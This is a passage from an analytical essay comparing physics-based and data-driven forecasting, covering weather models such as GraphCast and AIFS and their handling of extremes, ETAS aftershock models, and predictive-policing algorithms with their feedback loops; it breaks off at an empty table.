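The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed calculating the forecast from physical equations instead. Air is a fluid, and its velocity, density, pressure and temperature obey known equations. If you measure them on a grid, you can calculate how they will change over a short time, then repeat the calculation from the result. Richardson tried this by hand, using observations from 4 a.m. on 20 May 1910. He forecast that the pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, but it hardly changed. A rise that large is more than the difference in pressure between a fine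 day and the centre of a violent hurricane.

Gammaitoni and Vulpiani explain that Richardson's equations were too accurate because they described every motion of the air, including fast waves that don't affect the weather but ruin the calculation. In the 1940s and 1950s, Jule Charney, John von Neumann and their colleagues at Princeton wrote simpler equations that left out the fast waves. These equations allowed longer time steps and, run on an electronic computer, produced usable forecasts.

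This history does not really support Hosni and Vulpiani's conclusion that more data can make a forecast worse. Richardson had few observations, and his trouble came from the amount of detail in the equations. The history better supports their other conclusion, that having the right laws was not enough and someone who understood the atmosphere had to decide which parts of them to ignore.

A forecast also needs a complete description of the current atmosphere, but observations leave large gaps, especially over the oceans. Weather centres fill these gaps by data assimilation, which combines observations with a physical model. The model's last forecast provides a first guess for every point on the grid, and assimilation adjusts that guess towards new measurements in proportion to their reliability. If the model gives 14 degrees and an equally reliable thermometer gives 16, the estimate becomes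 15, and estimates for nearby places and related quantities are also corrected. The result, called an analysis, is the starting point of the next forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) pioneered a version that fits the model to observations spread over several hours, which *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) calls a major breakthrough.

Chaos limits how far ahead the equations can reach. In a chaotic system a small starting error δ₀ grows to about δ₀e^(λt) after a time t, where λ is the growth rate. The forecast therefore stays within a tolerance Δ only until

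T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀).

Because of the logarithm in the formula for T, better instruments extend the forecast only a little. If errors double every two days, a starting error of half a degree reaches 4 degrees after six days, and halving the starting error adds only two more days. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at around two weeks. They also run the model many times from slightly different starting states to produce an ensemble of forecasts. If 15 of the 50 forecasts have rain in Paris on Friday, the probability of rain is roughly 30 percent. The formula for T assumes that the forecaster knows the equations. Cecconi and colleagues stress that without them, the shortage of analogues limits prediction long before chaos does.

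### Fitting a neural network to the record

A learned weather model also forecasts in short time steps, but it computes each step with a neural network fitted to past weather. The usual procedure has five stages.

1. **Rebuild the past.** ECMWF has run a physical model through decades of old observations, correcting it with them as it went along. The result is a reanalysis, a complete record of the global atmosphere on a regular grid. Most learned models train on ECMWF's reanalysis ERA5, from 1979 onwards.
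2. **Choose the variables.** ECMWF's own learned model, AIFS, takes in temperature, wind, humidity and the height of the pressure surfaces at 13 levels, together with surface conditions, as *MAUSAM* (2025) describes.
3. **Fit one step.** The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and outputs the state six hours later. An algorithm adjusts its millions of internal numbers to reduce the error.
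4. **Repeat the step.** The network's output becomes its next input, so 40 steps make a ten-day forecast. Small errors can build up on the way, and ECMWF therefore trains AIFS further on chains of up to 12 steps, or 72 hours, according to *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026).
5. **Start from today and keep score.** The forecast begins from the same kind of analysis that a physical model would use. Researchers compare it with what happened, using the physical model as the baseline.

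GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, made the approach famous in 2023. It beat ECMWF's best single physical forecast on about 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. A year later, its successor GenCast produced ensembles of forecasts and beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97 percent of a similar set of combinations.

Weather services soon adopted the method. ECMWF put AIFS into routine operation on 25 February 2025, alongside its physical model, the IFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS outperforms the physical model for the vast majority of variables and lead times. A 51-member ensemble followed in July 2025. According to *Beyond Resolution* (2025), AIFS produces a ten-day global forecast in minutes and uses about a thousandth of the energy of a conventional system. NOAA, the US agency, introduced its own learned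 global models in December 2025, which it built by retraining GraphCast on American analyses. It also introduced an ensemble that combines learned and physical forecasts.

Ensembles need a score that rewards both accuracy and a spread that matches the forecast's actual uncertainty. Forecasters mostly use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the members' average distance from the outcome minus half their average distance from one another. Lower scores are better. If two members forecast 20 and 24 degrees and the temperature is 23, they miss by 2 degrees on average. The average distance between members, counting each member's zero distance from itself, is also 2, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. Two members at 10 and 34 have the same mean but score 6.

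*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to compare forecasts of near-surface temperature over land in 2022. Three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 25 percent lower than ECMWF's physical ensemble, and an operational version of GenCast had one 17 percent lower. But a simple statistical correction of the physical ensemble's mean and spread at each grid point, which weather services already apply in some form, reduced its CRPS by 14 percent. A good part of the learned models' lead therefore came from regular errors in the physical forecasts that a few fitted numbers could remove.

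Forecasting a hurricane's track is a harder test and matters more to the people in its path. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) turned the storm positions in each ensemble into a probability map and measured how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position. WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the paper) beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on about 90 percent of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025, and GenCast beat it on 78 percent. The comparison includes only ensemble members in which the storm appeared, but the learned models also did better at producing the storm.

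### Did the data replace the theory?

The success of these networks is evidence for Anderson's view. It also contradicts Hosni and Vulpiani's conclusion that a forecaster with data but no theory must fall back on time series and analogues. The reanalysis for 1979 to 2017, the period of GraphCast's original training data, contains about 57,000 six-hourly states of the globe. That is far too few by the analogue formula, but GraphCast still works.

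The likeliest explanation is that a network does not need the whole globe to repeat itself. The weather in Ireland six hours from now depends mostly on conditions within a few thousand kilometres, and air behaves in the same way over Ireland as over Japan. A cold front crossing a coast turns up in the archive thousands of times, although no complete map of the world ever recurs. GraphCast takes advantage of this by applying the same fitted rules all over its grid. With a million grid points, 57,000 global states contain almost 60 billion local examples. (Neighbouring examples are so alike that the useful number is much smaller, but it is still enormous.)

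Cecconi and colleagues were more careful than the later paper. They said that any analysis of time series "without any guess on the underlying dynamics" faces an exponential need for data. GraphCast's design contains a very good guess, that effects pass from place to place and that the same rules hold everywhere. Both assumptions come from physics, even if the program contains no equation for them.

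Physics also shaped the training data. A reanalysis is a physical model's output with fairly small corrections, so where nobody took measurements, the network trains on what the equations calculated. Meteorologists knew from theory which variables describe the state of the atmosphere, and the six-hour time step skips the fast waves that ruined Richardson's forecast. Each new forecast starts from an analysis that a physical model helped to make. *DAWP* (2025) lists the drawbacks of this dependence, including delays and the limited use of observations.

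The learned models therefore refute the claim that a forecaster without equations can only use analogues, but not the broader position of Hosni and Vulpiani. They recommended a compromise between modelling and data, and thought the hardest part was choosing the right level of description. Meteorologists had already made that choice for the networks, over a century of work.

A fairer test of Anderson's view would be a network trained on raw measurements, such as ECMWF's GraphDOP. ECMWF trained it on satellite and other observations alone, without reanalysis or a physical model, and its forecasts have some skill up to about five days ahead. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) describes such models as promising because they avoid the biases of physical models, but also identifies serious difficulties. Observations are sparse and uneven in quality,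 and a system that depends on them entirely is vulnerable when an instrument fails or is recalibrated.

*GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts satellite images of clouds up to six hours ahead. A version that also received a large-scale forecast from a global weather model did better than the same network with observations alone. This suggests that the images lack some information contained in the variables meteorologists usually use. It does not prove that physical equations are necessary, because the global forecast can itself come from a learned model.

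### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A physical model applies the same equations to every storm, including one unlike any before it. A neural network applies a rule fitted to the storms in the archive, and good average scores do not show how well it will forecast a storm stronger than any of those.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an early learned model. The data came from ERA5 and covered 1979 to 2015. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so they removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed the Category 3 to 5 storms and, in total, a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another on data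 that had a random quarter removed but kept all the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting values and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

The versions trained on strong storms forecast the new ones fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms hardly ever forecast a central pressure below 980 hectopascals. When the researchers started it from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 kilometres an hour within a day, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. Yet this version scored as well as the others on ordinary weather. Testing it only on global averages would have missed the failure,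 just as checking only the first five counts of regions in the circle misses the failure of the doubling rule.

Two further versions of FourCastNet were trained without strong storms from just one ocean, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They did much better there, and for 3 of 13 western Pacific storms their forecasts were about as good as those of the fully trained model. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had fitted in one ocean to another. But the deep low-pressure systems of the middle latitudes, which were still in the training data, did not help it forecast tropical cyclones of equally low pressure. Those systems draw their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water, so the relation between pressure and wind differs. A forecaster needs meteorology to recognise which storms work in the same way, which was the similarity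 that mattered here.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecast storms obeyed a balance that holds in real ones above the lowest layer of air:

g × dZ/dr = V²/r + fV.

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind speed, g the strength of gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side is the outward tendency of the circling air. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance, including those from the version trained on all the data, which still forecast the storms' strength reasonably well. Breaking a physical law is therefore a good reason to suspect a forecast, but it does not by itself explain why the other version failed.

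More recent models still underestimate the strength of storms. Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 and GenCast put the strongest winds in the right place more often than ECMWF's physical ensemble but made them too weak, while the physical ensemble's bias stayed within 10 percent. Part of the error comes from the training data, because ERA5 itself underestimates tropical cyclone winds, though later training on better analyses did not fully remove the bias. *WP-MIP* (2026) also reports skilful track forecasts but storms that are too weak. Tracks are easier to predict because they depend mainly on the ordinary large-scale winds that carry a storm along.

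### Record heat, cold and wind

Extreme temperatures provide many more cases. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind at each grid point in each calendar month from 1979 to 2017, and collected every later value that broke one of these records. In 2020 alone there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from the same events at neighbouring points. GraphCast and most of the other learned models beat HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast, on ordinary weather, but HRES was better on the records at almost all lead times. The learned models' forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was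 broken.

Much of this apparent failure to extrapolate may follow from how people train and score the models. Suppose tomorrow will bring either 30 or 40 degrees, with equal probability, and the record is 38. A model trained to minimise squared error should forecast 35, because the expected squared error is 25 for that forecast and 50 for a forecast of 40. It will therefore not forecast a record, even if it has the probabilities exactly right. HRES calculates one possible course of events, so it may well forecast 40.

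Scoring only the cases in which a record occurred makes the difference look worse. A forecaster who predicted a record every day would do splendidly on such a test, because it ignores false alarms. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, whose second author led the earlier study, counted both kinds of mistake for 2022. These are their results for heat records, over lead times from one to ten days:

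| Model | Records it missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Forecast records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records partly because it forecast 50% more records than occurred. The learned models did better at longer lead times on a score that also counts false alarms and weighs them more heavily than misses. Biegert and colleagues then separated the information in the forecasts from their tendency to run too high or too low, and found roughly the same amount of information for all the models, with somewhat less for Pangu-Weather. A city that fears heat deaths may reasonably prefer the forecast with more false alarms, but that choice depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are, not on which method predicts extremes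 better. The comparison isn't fully settled, because Zhang and colleagues had also tested for false alarms, in the earlier years and with partly different models, and HRES had still done better.

Ensembles avoid the problem of the single number, because 20 of 50 members can forecast a record while the rest do not. When Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, the learned models also did better on record heat. Three days ahead, the squared error of the probabilities for a record was 24 percent lower for WeatherNext 2 than for the physical ensemble, and 21 percent lower for GenCast. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 percent of the records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble forecast, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2. On 19 July 2022, when Britain first reached 40 degrees, London was hotter than any member of the physical ensemble had forecast even 12 hours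 ahead.

These figures depend on which reconstruction of the weather counts as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used the analyses from which ECMWF starts its own forecasts. Those analyses contain 795,818 record cases for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. With ERA5 as the truth, the learned models lost most of their advantage and were behind at some hours. Thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations supported the result from ECMWF's analyses, with WeatherNext 2 ahead by 10 to 19 percent, though both kinds of ensemble missed far more of the records at the stations. The test covers only temperature in a single year, and ECMWF has since refined the grid of its physical ensemble.

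I think the results from Wessel and colleagues are compatible with the finding about deleted storms, because when a place sets a local record, the network's training data usually include similar weather from elsewhere. Forty degrees was new to London but is common in southern Spain, and a network that applies the same rules across the grid can use what it learned from Spanish data to forecast English weather. FourCastNet similarly used what it learned from one ocean in forecasts for another. But when Sun's group removed strong storms from all the tropics, the network had no strong tropical storms left to learn from. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation.

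If a type of event is missing from records everywhere, a model needs another source of information about it. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) mentions remedies that include adding simulated extremes to the training data and combining learned models with physical ones. Developers are already working on a combination in which a learned forecast steers the large-scale pattern in a physical model, which computes the rest. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) predicts that this will blur the distinction between the two kinds of forecast. Adding simulated extremes would have a similar effect, because some of the training data would then come from theory instead of past records.

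### Weather in a warming climate

Climate change makes the weather non-stationary, since hot days become more frequent. It does not change the physical laws that govern how air moves, so the relation between the present weather and the next six hours remains stable, like the birth rate in the village whose population grew. That stability is almost enough to keep a physical model reliable, although modellers have tuned its formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes to observations of the present climate. Warming is more likely to make a neural network less accurate, because the network has fitted the relation only over the conditions in its archive, and warming moves the weather towards the edge of that range. Physics Today's *Meteorologists predict better weather forecasting with AI* (2019) reported the concern that climate change was making training data less representative.

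For forecasts of up to ten days, warming since the training data ended seems to have had little effect so far. The world is warming by about a quarter of a degree per decade, so a network whose data end five years ago is out of date by little more than a tenth of a degree on average. By comparison, the learned ensembles' average forecasts were typically wrong by 1.4 to 2.9 degrees on record-breaking days. Developers can also refit a model as often as they like. ECMWF gives AIFS its final training on recent years, partly to match the current climate. For the version with an ocean, those years are 2016 to 2022.

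Researchers are now building similar networks to simulate the climate over decades. Those simulations have to cover conditions that no archive contains yet, and researchers cannot refit a network to the weather of 2080 until it has been recorded.

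## One formula for earthquake aftershocks and for street crime

Seismologists forecast aftershocks with a formula that contains no law of mechanics, and in 2011 a group of mathematicians and social scientists adapted it to forecast burglaries. The formula works within narrow limits for earthquakes and to some extent for burglaries, where its most serious problems come from the police records it uses. Rehak uses policing software as his example of people treating a social process like a physical one, so his argument implies that the formula should work for earthquakes and fail for crime.

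### How the aftershock formula works

The formula is called ETAS, short for epidemic-type aftershock sequence, and the statistician Yosihiko Ogata introduced it in 1988. It divides earthquakes into background events, which happen at a steady rate in each place, and aftershocks. Every earthquake raises the rate of further earthquakes nearby for a while, so aftershocks have aftershocks of their own, much as each patient in an epidemic can infect others. In one common version, the expected rate at a place s and time t is

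λ(t, s) = μ(s) + Σ K × e^(α(Mᵢ − M₀)) / [(t − tᵢ + c)^p × (rᵢ² + d)^q].

The sum has one term for each past earthquake i, and the symbols have these meanings:

- μ(s) is the background rate at the place.
- Mᵢ is the magnitude of the past earthquake, M₀ is the smallest magnitude in the records, and α sets how many more aftershocks a larger earthquake has.
- t − tᵢ is the time since that earthquake, and p sets how quickly its effect fades.
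- rᵢ is the distance from it, and q sets how quickly the effect fades with distance.
- K sets the overall number of aftershocks, while c and d keep the result finite at the moment and place of the earthquake.

Suppose a district normally has 0.2 earthquakes a day of magnitude 3 or more, and distance hardly matters within it. Each extra unit of magnitude means ten times as many aftershocks, p is 1, and c is too small to matter. One day after a magnitude 6 earthquake, its aftershocks add 20 earthquakes a day to the normal rate. On day 9, one of the aftershocks has magnitude 5.

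| Days after the first earthquake | Background | Added by the magnitude 6 | Added by the magnitude 5 | Expected per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 20 | – | 20.2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

Government agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted ETAS for their forecasts, according to *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024). The form of the ETAS formula comes from decades of counting aftershocks, though researchers have since linked some of its parameters to physical properties of the rupture.

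### Why nobody can forecast a large earthquake

ETAS forecasts how many earthquakes to expect, but it gives very little information about how big the next one will be. It draws every magnitude from the same distribution, the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. About one in 10,000 earthquakes above magnitude 3 therefore reaches magnitude 7. On an ordinary day in the example, the chance of an earthquake that large is 0.002 percent. On the day after the magnitude 6 earthquake, the chance is a hundred times higher but still only 0.2 percent.

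That is useful to a rescue team deciding whether to enter a damaged building, but it does not predict the time, place and size of a large earthquake. The US Geological Survey says no scientist has ever successfully made such a prediction.

Although rock obeys the laws of mechanics as strictly as air does, those laws are not enough for a prediction without measurements of current conditions. Weather forecasters have such measurements of the atmosphere, but nobody can measure the forces and friction along a fault many kilometres underground. *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019) points out that seismologists have to calculate the stress from assumptions, for instance that the rock is the same throughout. The paper also cites a study in which physical models of stress did worse on their own than statistical methods at forecasting aftershocks.

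### Neural networks against a few fitted numbers

In August 2018 *Nature* reported in a news headline that artificial intelligence "nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks". Phoebe DeVries and her colleagues had trained a neural network to forecast where aftershocks would occur after a large earthquake. They divided the surrounding rock into cells and, for each cell, gave the network 12 numbers describing how the earthquake had changed the stress there. The network had 13,451 adjustable numbers and estimated the probability that each cell would contain aftershocks.

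They scored the forecast by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen cell with aftershocks a higher probability than a randomly chosen cell without them. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.85, and the physical measure of stress that seismologists usually used scored 0.58.

Mignan and Broccardo also reached 0.85, with two adjustable numbers instead of 13,451, by fitting a simple curve to a different measure of stress. Then they left out stress altogether. They used only the distance r from the rupture and the average slip d, which is how far the two sides of the fault moved past each other, both in metres:

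probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d.

The formula scored 0.86. With a slip of one metre, it gives an aftershock probability of 71 percent at 10 kilometres, 50 percent at 24 kilometres and 20 percent at 100 kilometres. Quadrupling the slip doubles each distance. So the network had learned little more than that aftershocks happen near the fault and that bigger earthquakes spread them further.

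The predicted probabilities are far too high. Only 5.4 percent of the cells that the network rated above 50 percent had aftershocks, and the simple formula did no better. The training data contained equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks, but on a real map most cells have none. The AUC depends only on how the cells are ranked, so it can be excellent even when the probabilities are far too high.

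Other tests overstated how well neural networks forecast, for different reasons. Stockman and colleagues examined a popular set of test data for Japan and found that its makers had left out the magnitude 9 earthquake of 2011 and its aftershocks as "outliers", although people need forecasts most at such times. The makers had also alternated training and test periods, so a network could be trained on an earthquake's aftershocks and then tested on the weeks just before them.

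For a fairer comparison, Stockman's group prepared records of Californian earthquakes, held back the most recent years, and tested five neural models against ETAS. None beat ETAS overall, though some came close on the timing of earthquakes. Two of the neural models could also simulate the coming day thousands of times, so the group could check whether the actual number of earthquakes fell within the simulated range. Across California, it did on 96 percent of days with ETAS and on 86 and 87 percent with the two neural models. In southern California, it did on 93 percent of days with ETAS and on 70 and 27 percent with the neural models.

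ETAS had a large advantage in this comparison because it used the magnitudes of past earthquakes, which the networks did not. Some of the networks also used only the last 20 earthquakes. The networks did worst after large earthquakes, when magnitude matters most, and best in quiet periods, when the background rate drifts and ETAS treats it as constant. Two earlier networks, which seismologists had adapted to use magnitudes, had moderately outperformed a version of ETAS that forecasts only timing. The result is good evidence that neural networks need the right inputs, as GraphCast did, though it is weak evidence against neural networks in general. *EarthquakeNPP* recommends building the known laws of aftershocks into the networks, and *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) takes up that idea, again with ETAS as the baseline.

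### From aftershocks to burglaries

Burglaries cluster in a similar way. After a burglary, the same house is more likely to be burgled again, which criminologists call repeat victimisation. Nearby houses are also at higher risk, which they call near-repeat victimisation. The usual explanation is that the burglar has learned how to get in and comes back, or tries a neighbouring house with the same weaknesses. Gang shootings can also set off further shootings when the victims' friends retaliate.

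Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011), therefore fitted a version of ETAS to 5,376 burglaries in the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles. A burglary has no magnitude, so they dropped that part. In the simpler version that police later used, the city consists of square boxes, and the expected rate of crime in box n is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

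Here μₙ is the box's background rate, the sum runs over past crimes in the box, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.1 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary immediately doubles the rate to 0.02, at which 98 days out of 100 would still pass without a burglary. A week later the rate is 0.015, and after a month it is almost back to normal.

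In the San Fernando Valley, the fitted model attributed only 13 percent of burglaries to earlier ones, and almost two thirds of those were at the same house as the earlier burglary. It classed the other 87 percent as background. Mohler and his colleagues then used the model to mark the riskiest tenth of the area for each day of 2005. Of the 2,627 burglaries that followed, 660 were in the marked places. The places marked by an existing type of crime map, which gave most weight to recent crimes nearby, contained 547. A randomly chosen tenth of the area would have contained about 263.

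The formula was useful, and it predicted burglaries better than a sensible baseline did. But the authors attribute its lead over the map to the background rate, which reflects that some streets always have more burglaries than others and which the map ignored. The resemblance between burglaries and aftershocks contributed little to that lead.

The two parts of the formula are also hard to tell apart. If a house with a broken back gate has a burglary in March and another in April, the first burglar may have come back, or two burglars may have noticed the same gate. Reinhart and Greenhouse (2017) showed in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* that such effects are generally confounded, so an analysis has to include both. The difference hardly matters for tomorrow's forecast, but it does matter for a longer one, because a burglar's interest fades over weeks, while a broken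 gate is a risk until somebody mends it.

### Field trials in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham founded PredPol to sell such forecasts to police departments. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of the method in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Five of the seven authors held shares in PredPol, and the other two worked for the police forces involved.

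The first test measured only accuracy. For each 12-hour shift, the algorithm and a professional crime analyst each chose 20 boxes of 150 by 150 metres. The researchers did not give these boxes to patrols, and counted the crimes that occurred inside them. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day on the task and relied mainly on where known offenders lived and worked. The Los Angeles analyst relied mostly on a map of recent crimes. The table gives the share of crimes that fell inside the chosen boxes. Its third column gives the share for a simple map of the boxes with the most crimes in the past seven days.

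| Police division | Random boxes | Seven-day map | Analyst | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 0.1% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 0.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.7% |

The algorithm did best everywhere and needed no analyst, but more than 90 percent of crimes happened outside its boxes. The seven-day map is also a weak baseline, because the algorithm used a year of records. Comparing the algorithm with a map of the past year's crimes would have been a better test of whether the aftershock term improves the predictions.

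The second test examined patrols in three divisions of Los Angeles. Each day, officers were randomly given either the algorithm's boxes or the analyst's, without being told which. Over 510 days, an average amount of patrolling was associated with a 7.4 percent drop in crime on the algorithm's days and a 3.5 percent drop on the analysts' days. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but this does not mean that the two drops differed significantly from each other. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) acknowledge that the data are not precise enough to conclude that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts did.

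### When a hit rate below 1 percent is good

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023. The best-known test of its forecasts is *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), published by The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology. It examined 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime in type, place and shift, a hit rate of less than half a percent. Rehak cites figures like this against predictive policing.

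A hit rate means little without a baseline. Suppose a town is divided into 1,000 boxes and has one burglary a day. A system that marks ten boxes every day makes 10,000 predictions in 1,000 days. If 50 of them come true, its hit rate is only 0.5 percent, but that is five times better than chance, because boxes chosen at random would have been right about 10 times. In a city where one box in five has a crime on any given day, a system with a 20 percent hit rate is no better than chance. Even the first town's system is no better than a map of last year's burglaries if the map would also have been right 50 times.

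Plainfield resembles the first town. The software issued 80 predictions a day, but the town had only 336 reported crimes of the relevant types in about 300 days. If each crime had matched one prediction, the hit rate would have been only 1.4 percent, so even a perfect forecaster would have scored badly on this measure.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) gives enough detail to estimate roughly how often random predictions would come true. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or some 460 of the boxes used in the analysis, and each prediction applied to a shift of just over 11 hours. The town had 139 reported robberies and serious assaults. If these were spread evenly, a prediction of one in a random box and shift would come true about once in 2,100 attempts, or 0.05 percent of the time. The software's hit rate for these crimes was 0.6 percent,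 around twelve times as high. For burglaries it was 0.1 percent, two or three times the random rate. The Markup's description of the software as only "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" therefore seems too harsh for robberies and assaults, although the matches came from just 20 separate incidents.

However, darts are very easy to beat. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported crime over 14 years occurred on 4.5 percent of the city's blocks. Anyone who knew those blocks could have done eleven times better than the darts without software. Police officers generally know such places. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many of her officers thought their experience led them to predictions similar to the software's. Nobody has published a comparison of Geolitica's predictions for Plainfield with a map of the previous year's crimes,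 which would show whether the software improved on simply knowing where crimes had occurred.

The test was possible only because the Plainfield police hardly used the predictions they had bought. Officers visited 129 of the 23,760 predicted locations, apparently by coincidence. When police act on a forecast and no crime occurs, it may mean that the forecast was wrong or that the patrol deterred the crime. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7 percent of crimes when nobody patrolled them and 3.9 percent when officers did. The researchers took the drop as a sign that patrols worked, but the counts were 46 crimes and 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

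### Recorded crime and the patrols that record it

Seismologists also have incomplete records, since their instruments miss small earthquakes. They estimate the magnitude above which the instruments detect every earthquake, and discard the data below it. In southern California, better equipment has lowered that threshold from 3.25 to 1.8. Police have no similar threshold above which every crime is recorded. According to a 2019 US government report, only 41 percent of victims of violent crime told the police. Drug possession seldom has a victim to report it, so it usually enters the records only where officers are looking.

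Police use crime forecasts to decide where to patrol, so a forecast can change both which crimes happen and which are recorded, whereas an aftershock forecast affects neither the earthquakes nor the seismometers. Officers may prevent a burglary, which makes a good forecast look wrong, or find an offence that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, which makes a bad forecast look right. The new records are then used to make the next forecast.

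In *To predict and serve?* (2016), the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac estimated where people used illegal drugs in Oakland, California, by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were about 200 times more frequent in a few mostly poor and non-white neighbourhoods than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then used the police records to run PredPol's published algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have sent patrols mainly to the neighbourhoods that already dominated the records. The patrols would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

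Next they assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The forecast rate in the targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere, even though the simulation did not assume any increase in drug use there.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to an urn of coloured balls. It works like this:

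1. The urn contains red balls for district A and black balls for district B, in proportion to the crimes on record.
2. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the only officer to that district.
3. If the officer finds a crime, a ball of the same colour goes into the urn.
4. The next day's draw uses the new mixture.

Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. A fair share of patrols for B would be 11/21, or 52 percent. With equal numbers of balls at the start, 52 percent of the new balls are indeed black. But once 80 percent of the balls are black, B also gets 80 percent of the visits, and its share of new balls is

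(0.8 × 11) / (0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 10) = 81 percent.

B's share of new balls is always slightly higher than its current share, so in the long run all patrols go to B. If the two districts have the same crime rate, the final division of patrols depends on luck. If we start with one ball of each colour, every division is equally likely, and nobody can tell from the records that the districts are the same.

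If we ignore chance and start with one ball of each colour, B would need about 30 billion recorded crimes before it received 90 percent of the patrols. Patrols concentrate in one district much faster when crime rates differ more, or when old records drop out, as in PredPol's system, which used only the past 365 days. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, removing 1 percent of the balls each day. Within 1,000 days nearly all patrols went to the first district, though its fair share was 57 percent.

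They also proposed a remedy, which is to discard some of the crimes patrols find in each district, in proportion to how often they visit it. If A gets 90 of 100 visits and B gets 10, and officers find crimes on a tenth of visits to either, the police will record nine crimes in A and one in B. Discarding 90 percent of A's and 10 percent of B's leaves 0.9 for each, so the districts correctly appear equal. This works only if the police keep track of which crimes their patrols discovered.

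### What if victims report the crimes?

Brantingham and his colleagues replied that PredPol did not use drug arrests. In Los Angeles it forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims mostly report themselves, regardless of where police patrol. The Markup (2021) also noted that Lum and Isaac had not studied any predictions PredPol had issued.

The next table gives B's long-run share of patrols in the urn model, both when all records come from patrols and when patrols and residents' reports count equally. It assumes that residents of both districts report crimes at the true rate.

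| Crime rates in A and B | Fair share for B | Records from patrols only | Half from residents' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
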